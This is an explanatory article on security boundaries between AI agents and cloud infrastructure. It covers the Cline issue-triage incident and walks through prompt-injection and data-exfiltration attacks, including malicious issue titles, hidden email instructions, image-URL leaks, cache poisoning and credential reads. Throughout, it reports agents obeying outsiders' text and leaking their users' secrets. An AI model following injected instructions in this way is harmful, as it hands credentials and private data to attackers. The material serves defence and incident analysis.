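# Security boundaries between AI model outputs, cloud automation and deployment infrastructure

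## How a model's output reaches cloud systems, and how those systems reach the model

A security boundary in computing is a point that data or commands should pass only after a check. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made some of these boundaries hard to find. These models take in text and produce text, and when chatbots were new, a person usually decided whether to act on the output. Many companies have since removed that step. Their models write commands that other software immediately carries out to publish code, start and stop servers, and edit customer records. As a result, a model's misreading can now delete a database, where before it would have produced only bad text.

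Cloud systems can also affect the model. A deployed model is a large file on a computer, usually a rented one, with layers of ordinary software around it. Anyone who can alter the file, the computer or the software can change what the model does or read what people send it.

### The parts

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a paper on securing agents that manage computer infrastructure, describes how the agent receives a goal, picks a tool, observes the result and repeats until it decides that the goal is met. The model only writes text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names an operation and fills in the details, and an ordinary program performs the operation. The result goes back into the text that the model reads next, so it can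 influence which tool the model picks next. Many products connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool comes with a plain-language description for the model to read.

Most of the systems that agents act on run in the cloud, on computers that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Engineers create, configure and delete these machines through the control plane, a set of interfaces that accept requests over the network. Each request carries a credential, which is a key, token or role that lets its holder act on a system. The control plane checks the credential but cannot check the holder's reason for making the request.

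Programs in the cloud commonly run in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs on the same machine. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single kernel flaw can be enough for a program to break out of its container. A large service may consist of hundreds of containers spread over many machines, and Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for managing them. An engineer declares how many copies of each program should be running, and Kubernetes starts and stops containers until the count is right. The machines it manages form a cluster. Each program in the cluster can have its own identity, and administrators attach permissions to that identity.

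New versions of a program reach the cluster or the public through a build pipeline (also called CI/CD), which automatically tests, packages and publishes software when a developer submits a change. The pipeline holds the publishing credentials, so controlling it can mean controlling the product. For the coding agent Cline, a chain of such automation linked the title of an issue (a public report on the code-hosting site GitHub) to a software release.

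Companies also use software as a service, which is software they do not run themselves, such as email, sales records and the help desk. An integration is a standing connection between two of these products, with a credential that lets one read or write in the other. An agent may have integrations with the help desk, the code host and the cloud account at once, so a stranger's message to the help desk could affect the cloud account in a few steps.

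### One request, from ticket to server

Suppose a company runs an online booking service for dentists and has put an agent in charge of technical complaints. A receptionist at one practice reports in a ticket that the booking page has been slow since eight o'clock. The security boundaries this request crosses have no standard names, so this section uses plain labels.

The help-desk software gives the model the ticket and the company's instructions for handling tickets in one stretch of text. The content boundary separates outsiders' text, such as the ticket, from the instructions the model follows. If the boundary holds, the model treats the ticket as a description of a problem and does not follow any instructions in it.

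The agent looks up the load on the booking service, finds three overloaded copies and writes a tool call to run six. This call is only text and hasn't changed anything yet. The action boundary lies between this text and the software that executes it. A company can execute every call as it arrives, but it is safer to have a program first check, for example, whether six is within a permitted range or whether a change during opening hours needs an engineer's approval.

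The tool then sends the request to Kubernetes with the agent's credential. The credential boundary is the line between what a task needs and what the credential permits. This task only needs permission to change one number for one service. If someone gave the agent an administrator's credential because that was quicker to set up, the agent could also use the same channel to delete the service or read the company's passwords, and Kubernetes would treat both requests as authorized.

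Kubernetes starts three more containers, the page speeds up, and the agent replies to the receptionist. The agent has itself been running in a container, with some machines and networks within reach and perhaps other agents nearby. The environment boundary separates the running agent from those surroundings. It matters most when an agent writes and runs its own code, such as a script to find out why the page was slow. Companies can run such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach, and can restrict egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. Without those limits, a script can send whatever it finds to any address on the internet.

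### Why the content boundary leaks

Now suppose the ticket comes from someone who wants to take down the booking service. Below the complaint, they ask the software to reduce the number of copies to zero. If the model treats that request as an instruction, the ticket is a successful prompt injection. Every later step then works as designed. The tool call is well formed, the credential is valid, and Kubernetes stops the containers.

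Attackers can also inject instructions through text other than tickets. Podala Narasimha lists log lines, labels on cloud resources and the descriptions of third-party tools, and adds that some agents keep notes between sessions, so one injection can persist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions for an agent to forward its user's messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, and it can work wherever the agent that summarizes the mail follows those instructions.

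In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C argues that the resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection, a familiar older attack, misleads security engineers. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A badly built website inserts whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, so a visitor can type SQL and get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database engine then cannot interpret the text as a command, whatever it contains.

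A language model has no such separation. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one from everything that came before, including both the company's instructions and the stranger's ticket. Developers can mark the ticket as data, train the model to give priority to the real instructions, or run a detector over incoming text. David C regards all three as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. These measures make a successful attack less likely. Filters for known phrases are the weakest of them, since an attacker can always find another wording.

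He concludes that injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. His argument is based on how present models work, and it does not prove that nobody could build a model that keeps the two apart. But OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### How often injection works now

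The best case for optimism comes from Anthropic's own browser software, where no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. Other measurements have also improved a great deal. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported, attackers hijacked a screen-operating agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 in 17.8% of single attempts. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In Anthropic's September test of screen-operating agents, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1.

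The most useful comparison between companies comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that holds public competitions in hijacking agents. It built a benchmark from attacks competitors submitted, and Britain's AI Security Institute, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and companies that develop models took part. The attacks aim to cause irreversible harm, such as theft or destruction of data, in coding, tool use and screen operation. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Attackers succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time against most rival models in Anthropic's comparison when given 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports a success rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of attacks, down from 27.0% for its predecessor. On OpenAI's own automated test of injection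 through third-party text, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks.

These benchmarks replay known attacks, and Anthropic warns that a fixed set can give a false sense of security. Its own results support the warning. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that refines its attacks by practising on the test scenarios. In 40 coding scenarios, an earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios. Probes, which are separate detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, reduced that rate to 18.21%.

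Fable 5.1 did better against the stronger Shade, but 56.87% of attempts still succeeded without probes and 12.80% with them. Even with probes, at least one of the 200 attempts worked in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The successful attacks without probes all came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 ships with a filter meant to stop customers from misusing it for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and the filter passes the conversations it flags to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. About 64% of the requests in this test went to the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack.

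Anthropic fairly describes this test as highly permissive, since real attackers seldom get to rehearse on the system they mean to attack, and 200 failed attempts should attract attention. The figures also date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the new model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9. Still, a rate that can rise from under 3% to over 90% when somebody builds a better attacker is a poor basis for protecting a production database. A company can reasonably use these numbers to choose between models, but not to predict what will happen when an injection gets through, which depends on the other boundaries.

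### Confused deputies and least privilege

David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose a trainee at the booking company may not open the payroll file, but the company's reporting agent may. The trainee can get a summary of payroll by asking the agent for one, without stealing a credential. The file server checks the agent's permissions, which are valid, but receives no information that the request came from the trainee.

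Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it acts. With a language model, David C argues, some risk always remains, so designers should assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. A system that cannot tolerate that may be a bad place for a language model. He favours safeguards made of ordinary, predictable code that limit what the system can do. He also commends a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The rule would have stopped both the hostile ticket and the honest one, since a receptionist has no right to add servers either, and an engineer would have had to approve the honest change. Much of the difficulty in designing agents lies in this trade-off between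 blocking attacks and letting agents handle legitimate requests without human approval.

Least privilege, an older principle, means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. The ticket agent's credential could allow it to change the number of copies of the booking service and nothing more. An injected instruction to delete the customer records would then fail even if the model acted on it, but an instruction to set the number of copies to zero would still succeed. Kubernetes grants its ordinary permissions by type of operation and type of resource, and as Podala Narasimha points out, they cannot allow scaling while forbidding scaling to zero. A separate check has to inspect the requested number of copies.

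### From the cloud back to the model

The risks discussed so far start with text that a model reads. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour or see its users' data may find it easier to go through the systems that run the model. The supply boundary separates a deployed model from those who supply or administer its code, files and settings.

The booking company wrote little of the software that runs its agent. Developers assemble such systems from packages, which are ready-made code downloaded from public registries and often updated automatically. One common package is a gateway, which passes requests between a company's programs and the models they use. Because a gateway handles prompts and answers and usually holds the models' credentials, a tampered version can expose all three. LiteLLM, one such gateway, had two compromised releases. Similarly, an outside company that operates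 a tool over MCP can rewrite the tool's description at any time. The model will read the new description, so the change can act as a prompt injection.

The model arrives as a file of weights, the numbers that training produced. An attacker who can replace that file could substitute a model that behaves normally except on a few chosen inputs. Some file formats can also contain program code that runs when a machine loads the file. The inference server, which loads the weights and answers requests, keeps both the weights and the users' text in memory. An intruder who controls it can copy either one or alter the answers. If several customers share a server, a flaw in it may expose one customer's data to another.

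An administrator doesn't need to exploit a flaw to tamper with a model or copy it. Write permission for cloud storage may be enough to replace the model file, and read permission may be enough to copy it. An administrator with access to the settings can also rewrite the standing instructions sent to the model with every request, send traffic to a different model or turn off the logs. Partly for this reason, developers of the strongest models now guard against access by their own staff. When OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety framework, it strengthened its internal controls, which include encrypting the model's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and tighter limits on access to them.

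An agent can also hold an administrator's permission. If the ticket agent has that permission for the cluster it runs in, a hostile ticket could lead it to change its own instructions, loosen its own limits or erase the record of what it did. A failure at the content boundary would then become a failure at the supply boundary, without an outsider logging in. Podala Narasimha gives a sample Kubernetes policy that prohibits part of this by forbidding agents to modify programs in the section of the cluster where the agents run.

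## Cline: from a GitHub issue title to a software release

The company Cline makes an open-source coding agent, also called Cline. Developers add it to a code editor as an extension or install it as a command-line program from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The company has celebrated its five-millionth installation. To sort bug reports, Cline set up a separate agent like the one in the invented dentists' example, and this agent gave strangers a possible route to publishing software in the company's name. On February 17, 2026, an outsider who held one of Cline's credentials published a version of the command-line program on npm. Most public information about the case comes from Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and from *Clinejection* (2026) by Khan, the security researcher who had reported the route nearly seven weeks before that release.

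### The route

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to read each new issue and write a first response. It ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build pipeline service. A GitHub Actions workflow is a file that lists jobs to run when triggered, for example by a new issue or at a set time each night. Each job runs on a temporary machine, and the workflow can pass it secrets, which are credentials GitHub stores for the repository. Cline's workflow used the Claude Code action, a ready-made component from Anthropic that runs the coding agent Claude Code within a job.

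By default, the Claude Code action responds only to people who can change the repository's code. Cline turned that restriction off, so anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The workflow also copied the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions. The only remaining defense at the content boundary was the ability of the model, Claude Opus 4.5, to recognize an attack. In every test Khan ran, the model followed the instructions in a malicious title.

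There was no action boundary. The agent had a shell, which ran any command the model wrote, and it could also edit files and browse the web. Sorting issues requires none of these powers. No program checked the agent's commands and no person approved them. An attacker could write an issue title that led the agent to install a software package, and packages can contain scripts that run during installation, before the model could inspect them. Cline later called the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

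Cline had restricted the job's GitHub token so that it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. The only other credential the job could access directly was an API key for Anthropic's models. An intruder with only these two credentials could have run up a bill for model use and defaced some issues.

Those restrictions did not help, because GitHub does not apply them to the build cache. A build cache keeps files from one run, usually downloaded packages, so that the next run can start faster. Any workflow on a repository's default (main) branch can read from the shared cache and add to it, even if its file never mentions caching. Cline's nightly job, which published a test version at about 2 a.m. UTC, ran on the same branch and loaded packages from the same cache. Someone who controlled the issue-sorting job could therefore leave altered packages for the nightly job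 to run. GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, but Khan had already published a tool that gets around this. Although the two jobs ran on separate machines at different times, no environment boundary separated them, because the nightly job trusted files that the issue-sorting job could write.

The nightly job held tokens for npm and for two registries of editor extensions, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code Marketplace and Open VSX. The credential boundary failed because Cline used these tokens for test versions, but they could also publish production versions. Both extension registries tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve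 production releases, which reduced the exposure. But that rule applied to Cline's workflows on GitHub, and a registry accepts a release from anyone who presents a valid token.

A hostile release published to the registries would have put every developer who used Cline at risk. Many editors update their extensions automatically, and an extension runs with its user's full permissions, so the release could have read source code and credentials on a very large number of machines.

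### From the report to the release

Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote again on January 8, messaged Cline's chief executive on January 18, and made a last attempt on February 7, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens that day. It correctly replaced the tokens for the two extension registries, but for npm, somebody deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked npm's management page for the organization, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. On February 10, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed the message on to Cline, which replied the next day that it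 had revoked everything.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the unauthorized one as deprecated at 11:30, after it had been live for about eight hours. The unauthorized version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added line that installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer.

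The usual estimate of about 4,000 downloads comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity. This fits the package's normal traffic, since *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads over 30 days, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. Automated builds also download packages, so the number of people affected was probably smaller.

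Likhith and Plate disagree about how much harm the release could do. Likhith treats OpenClaw as a lasting foothold for an attacker, since it can run permanently in the background with access to credentials. Plate rates the impact as low because the release installed OpenClaw without starting that background service, and compares the attack to a prank. The single line added to the release supports Plate's assessment. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data.

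### Who took the token, and how

Nobody has publicly confirmed how the npm token left Cline's systems. Khan's route is the obvious candidate, but he tested it only on a copy of Cline's repository under his own account. He reproduced only the first stage, in which a malicious issue title causes the agent to run code.

The best evidence that someone other than Khan tried the attack on Cline's real repository comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury found a deleted issue in a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened it on Cline's repository on January 28, with a title that closely followed the text of Khan's tests. Khan denied that the account was his. He confirmed that his mirror of the repository had been public until recently, so anyone watching his activity could have copied the attack 12 days before he published it. Khan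 had separately noticed odd failures in Cline's release jobs between January 31 and February 3, of a kind that his own tool can cause when it malfunctions.

The evidence for the later steps is weaker. The account's owner had deleted the script that the January issue pointed to, and Bargury could not recover it. He still concludes with high confidence that this person stole the credentials and published the release, probably as a demonstration, since the same account had just been probing another company's test repository that was open to bug hunters. But the stolen token could have passed to someone else, and the anonymous correspondent of February 10 could be a third person. According to SafeDep's independent analysis, *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026), the exact method of the theft remains unconfirmed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) qualifies the same chain of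 events with "reportedly". Cline describes what an attacker could have done through the workflow but does not say that the token was stolen that way.

Whether Khan was right to publish depends partly on when the attacker got the tokens. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) places the exploitation eight days after his disclosure, which makes it look as if the disclosure showed the attacker what to do. If Bargury is right, the attacker had the tokens before February 9. In that case, publication got the vulnerability fixed, and Cline's mistake with the npm token made the release possible. Khan's public mirror may still have given the attacker the idea.

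### Cline's repairs

Removing the agent closed the entry point immediately. Cline has promised that any similar automation in future will have read-only access and no shell. This is a large improvement, although a read-only agent can still leak a credential if the machine holds one and the agent can send or post text.

Cline also stopped using the cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. This change adds a few minutes to each build, but it would have blocked Khan's route even if Cline had kept the agent. Khan had recommended it, along with separate package names and publisher accounts for nightly versions, so that an attacker could not use a stolen nightly token to publish to ordinary users. Cline's list of completed repairs does not include that separation, though the company is reviewing all its automation credentials.

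Cline now publishes to npm without a stored token. GitHub gives the release job a short-lived signed statement identifying its workflow and repository, and npm accepts this in place of a token, so there is no lasting credential to steal or forget to revoke. Plate found that Cline had set this up before the attack but had not disabled publishing with a stored token. Version 2.3.0 was published that way, so it lacked the signed record of origin that earlier releases carried, and StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it within 14 minutes. The new arrangement would not by itself stop an intruder whose code runs inside the authorized release job, so the change to the cache is still necessary.

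To prevent a repeat of the February 9 error, staff who replace a credential must now check the old one itself, for example by testing that it no longer works, and may not rely on a management page. The most damaging failure may have come earlier, when Cline left a report for 39 days that it could act on in 30 minutes. Bargury's recovered issue dates from that period. Cline said it was setting up a formal process for security reports, with deadlines and a monitored inbox, and had brought in outside firms to audit its pipeline.

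### Google's three responses

Cline's maintainers could have known about the danger when they added the agent. Earlier in December 2025, *PromptPwnd*, which Daelman wrote for the security company Aikido, had described the general pattern, in which a workflow shows strangers' text to an agent that holds credentials and has tools that can use or reveal them. Daelman found the pattern in workflows built on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and on a GitHub service, and at no fewer than five Fortune 500 companies. He called the setting that Cline would later use to admit all GitHub users "extremely dangerous". In his tests, it almost always let an outsider obtain a privileged GitHub token, even when Claude fetched the outsider's text itself instead of receiving it in the prompt. Keeping issue titles out of the prompt, as some advice after the Cline case recommends, would therefore have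 been a weak defence.

Google's repository for its coding agent, Gemini CLI, had the same weakness. Aikido set up a private copy of the repository with test credentials and got the agent to write them into the text of an issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack he developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It stole credentials from agents made by Google, Anthropic and GitHub and sent them out through GitHub comments, logs or proposed code changes. Google's Gemini agent posted its full key in a public comment. Google paid a bounty of $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. Guan told SecurityWeek that the warnings left the underlying danger unchanged because the agent still had the same tools (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot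 Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

A third finding came from Elad Meged of the security company Novee, who showed attacks on the Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agents in the vendors' own repositories at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on the talk, Google had removed the credentials from the process in which its agent ran commands, but the parent process still held them and the agent could read them there. The list of permitted commands did not prevent this, because the software checked the list when it registered a tool, not when it ran a command. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Google rated the flaw 10.0, the top of the standard severity scale, and responded by changing what Gemini CLI trusts when no person is present to approve its actions.

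### Anthropic's successive patches

Anthropic received more of these reports than the other vendors, and its fixes show how hard it is to secure a powerful agent by closing one path at a time. The first report came from RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese firm GMO Flatt Security. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that the Claude Code action trusted any GitHub App, a kind of automated account, although anybody can create one. An outsider could have used this to alter the action's own source code, which other repositories download. RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

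RyotaK then reported that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues used the setting that admits everyone. Anthropic's documentation described the setting as risky, but projects that copied the example took on the same risk. Over the next three months, Anthropic stopped publishing summaries of the agent's work by default, removed credentials from the environment of the commands the agent runs, and made the action ignore issues edited after the workflow starts. It paid him $4,800 in total. He still advises against using the setting, and has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

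Comment and Control included an attack on another Anthropic product, an agent that reviews proposed code changes for security flaws. Guan used the title of a proposed change to make the agent publish its own credentials as though they were a finding. Anthropic rated the problem 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and blocked the single command he had used. According to his account, preserved in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the company also told him that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan replied that other commands would reveal the same information, and that the only defensible approach is to list the tools an agent needs and refuse the rest.

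Within weeks, Microsoft's researchers obtained similar information without running any commands. By then, the Claude Code action ran shell commands in a sandbox without credentials, but Microsoft (2026) found that its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main process, and could read the credentials held there. In a laboratory set-up that admitted all users, the agent disclosed its Anthropic key even though the model was trained not to reveal such keys and GitHub scans for leaked credentials. Microsoft reported this on April 29, and Anthropic blocked access to the files involved on May 5.

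Meged's attacks on Claude Code, presented in August, continued for three more rounds. Anthropic had approved a command for uploading code that could be made to start another program. After Anthropic removed it, he found a command for reading files that Anthropic had left out of its restrictions. Anthropic at first replied that reading such files was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it meant to defend against, and then closed the channel he had used to extract the results. He then leaked a secret through public download counts on a website that the agent could visit without permission. Underhill reports that Anthropic issued several patches and eventually gave the flaw an official identifier, CVE-2026-54316.

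All of these were demonstrations by researchers, and a workflow is exposed only under particular settings. Guan acknowledges that GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows that handle code changes proposed from outsiders' copies of a repository. But Microsoft began its research after seeing attackers try injection against agents from several vendors in public repositories. One attempt, hidden in a feature request, led the agent to add code to a documentation page. The code would have stolen visitors' login sessions if a maintainer had accepted the change. Microsoft believes the attacker was practising on a copy of a well-known project.

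### When one job trusts another's files

GitHub's own agent, Copilot, had more layers of protection than the other agents in Comment and Control. GitHub filtered credentials out of the environment of Copilot's commands, scanned code for anything that looked like a credential before publishing it, and restricted outbound traffic with a firewall. According to Guan, all three failed. Another process on the machine still held the credentials, simply changing their encoding hid them from the scanner, and the firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub, where the agent did its work. A person had to assign the hostile issue to Copilot first, but could not see the attack because GitHub does not display some parts of an issue that the agent reads. GitHub initially closed the report as a known issue. After Guan supplied more evidence, it reopened the report, paid $500, described the problem as an architectural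 limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure.

The case closest to Cline's involves a workflow for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that handled new issues in two stages. The first stage only classified the issue. An ordinary program checked the classification, and the second stage, which had a GitHub token, applied a label. According to the notes on Meged's talk, both stages used the same working folder, and Codex treats a file with a certain name in that folder as instructions. An attacker could submit an issue that led the first stage to write that file. The classification would still pass the check, and the second stage would follow the attacker's instructions with access to the token. OpenAI split the stages into separate jobs with separate copies of the code, made the sandbox read-only and protected the instruction file. Underhill adds that other organizations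 with similar multi-stage workflows may still be exposed.

Microsoft recommends that a workflow that includes an agent never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. Cline's issue-sorting job broke this rule because it held the key for Anthropic's models. If the key had not been on the machine, the job might have appeared to comply, but an attacker could still have reached the publishing tokens through the cache. To apply the rule safely, a company has to count the secrets of every later job that loads files the agent's job can write as ones the agent can access.

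## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce: business assistants that leak data

A stranger could make the agent that sorted Cline's issues run any command. Many office assistants can do far less. They search a company's records and answer questions about them, and some cannot send messages. In 2025, researchers showed that even these assistants could leak private data to an outsider, because the software may contact other computers when it displays an answer.

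Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software, including Outlook for email and Teams for chat and meetings. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the best-known attack on it. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with the customer and sales records companies keep in its customer relationship management (CRM) software. Both products routinely read text from strangers. Anyone can email a Copilot user, and companies can put a public form on their websites that sends enquiries straight to Salesforce.

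### EchoLeak: an email nobody had to open

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches the employee's mail, chats and files for relevant material and adds what it finds to the text the model reads. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer questions about documents that were not in its training data, but it can also put a stranger's email in the same input as confidential files.

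In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak data, even if the recipient never opened it. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, the model followed instructions hidden in the text. It copied sensitive details from the other material it had retrieved into the web address of an image in its answer. When the program displaying the answer tried to load the image, it sent that address, including the data, to a server the attacker controlled. The user would have seen at most a broken image, and nothing in the answer pointed to the email.

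Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to click on anything. The attacker still had to wait for the victim to ask Copilot a suitable question, and could get only what the victim was allowed to read, though for a finance director that might include most of the company's secrets. The credential boundary was weak even before the attack, because Copilot could search everything the user could read, although a question about one project needs only a few documents.

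*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft's score counts as critical. Both agreed that an attacker needed neither an account nor any help from the victim. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and completed them in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on June 11. Microsoft knew of no abuse against customers.

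Only the researchers who reported EchoLeak are known to have carried it out, though Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025) described the technique as an extended version of a leak already found in a dozen products. He expected it wherever a system combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

### Why Microsoft's filters failed

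Microsoft had expected attacks like this and had set up three filters to stop them. One was a classifier that checked incoming text for signs of prompt injection. Aim got past it with an email that read like an ordinary business request to the employee. Colleagues and clients also ask people to gather documents, so the wording alone does not reveal an attack. This request was illegitimate because an outsider had written it and Copilot would act on it, and a classifier that judges wording can easily miss that.

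Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation with more than one way to write a link or an image. The filter caught the usual form but missed a less common one, which the display software still rendered. Such a filter works only if it interprets every answer exactly as the display software does, so adding a feature to the display can break it.

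The last defence was a content security policy, which tells the browser which domains a page may load images from. The policy did not allow the attacker's domain, but it did allow a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser contacted the Teams service, and the service, acting as a confused deputy, contacted the attacker's server. The policy restricted which servers the browser could contact, but not what those servers did with the request.

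According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's fixes included removing the overlooked kinds of link and image from incoming outside text and, reportedly, adding an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. The option is the stronger measure because it does not depend on recognizing an attack, but it makes Copilot less useful to anyone who wants help with a customer's email.

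### ForcedLeak: a web form and an expired domain

The Salesforce case involved Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts a form on a company's website and stores each submission as a lead, or possible customer. In July 2025, researchers at Noma Security found they could submit instructions through this form. The Register (2025) reported that fields such as name and email address accepted only 40 to 80 characters, too few for the attack, but the description field accepted 42,000. Short fields don't reliably prevent such attacks, though, because the title of a GitHub issue was long enough for one in Khan's tests of Cline's workflow.

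The submission did nothing until an employee asked Agentforce to process the new lead. The agent then followed both the employee's request and the stranger's instructions. It looked up other records in the CRM and put their contents into the address of an image, which the employee's browser tried to load. The data within reach included customers' contact details and information about sales in progress, according to *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025).

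Salesforce also had a list of allowed domains. It presumably had a good reason to include one domain when it made the list, but nobody removed that domain when its registration lapsed. Noma bought it for $5, and the browser then sent the data straight to the researchers, without the kind of relay that EchoLeak needed.

Noma first rated the flaw 9.1 and later 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Any organization that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on was exposed. Salesforce took back the expired domain and, on September 8, six weeks after Noma's report, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. Noma published its findings on September 25. Salesforce declined to tell The Register whether anyone had abused the flaw, so the public evidence about abuse is weaker than for EchoLeak. Aim's head, Itay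 Ravia, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak and that many other agent platforms were vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

### Why displaying an answer is an action

Both leaks started when the content boundary failed, but the data got out because the action boundary failed too. An image in an answer works much like a tool call, because the program that displays the answer sends a request to whatever address the model wrote. The vendors had not set this up as a tool, so nobody had to approve its use. Copilot could not send email by itself, as Reddy and Gujral point out, and security reviewers who checked only its official tools could have concluded that it had no way to send data out.

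Treating display as an action also makes the leak easier to stop. A display program can refuse to load images from unapproved addresses without working out whether someone has deceived the model. This causes little inconvenience, because business answers rarely need images from unknown websites. Links can also carry data in their addresses, but they are harder to restrict because people often want an assistant to provide them. However, a link sends nothing until somebody clicks it, so the user has at least a chance to notice something odd.

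Some assistants can send requests without displaying anything. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web to compile reports. Users can also connect it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email led the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from the service's servers, it might leave no trace in the victim's browser or the employer's monitoring. A customer who finds no sign of such a leak therefore cannot rule one out, and has to rely on the vendor to check its records.

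### Salesloft Drift: a theft that deceived no model

Between the publication of EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, an intruder actually stole large amounts of data from Salesforce customers, without using prompt injection. The intruder got in through Drift, Salesloft's chat agent for sales enquiries. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's account in another without learning the password.

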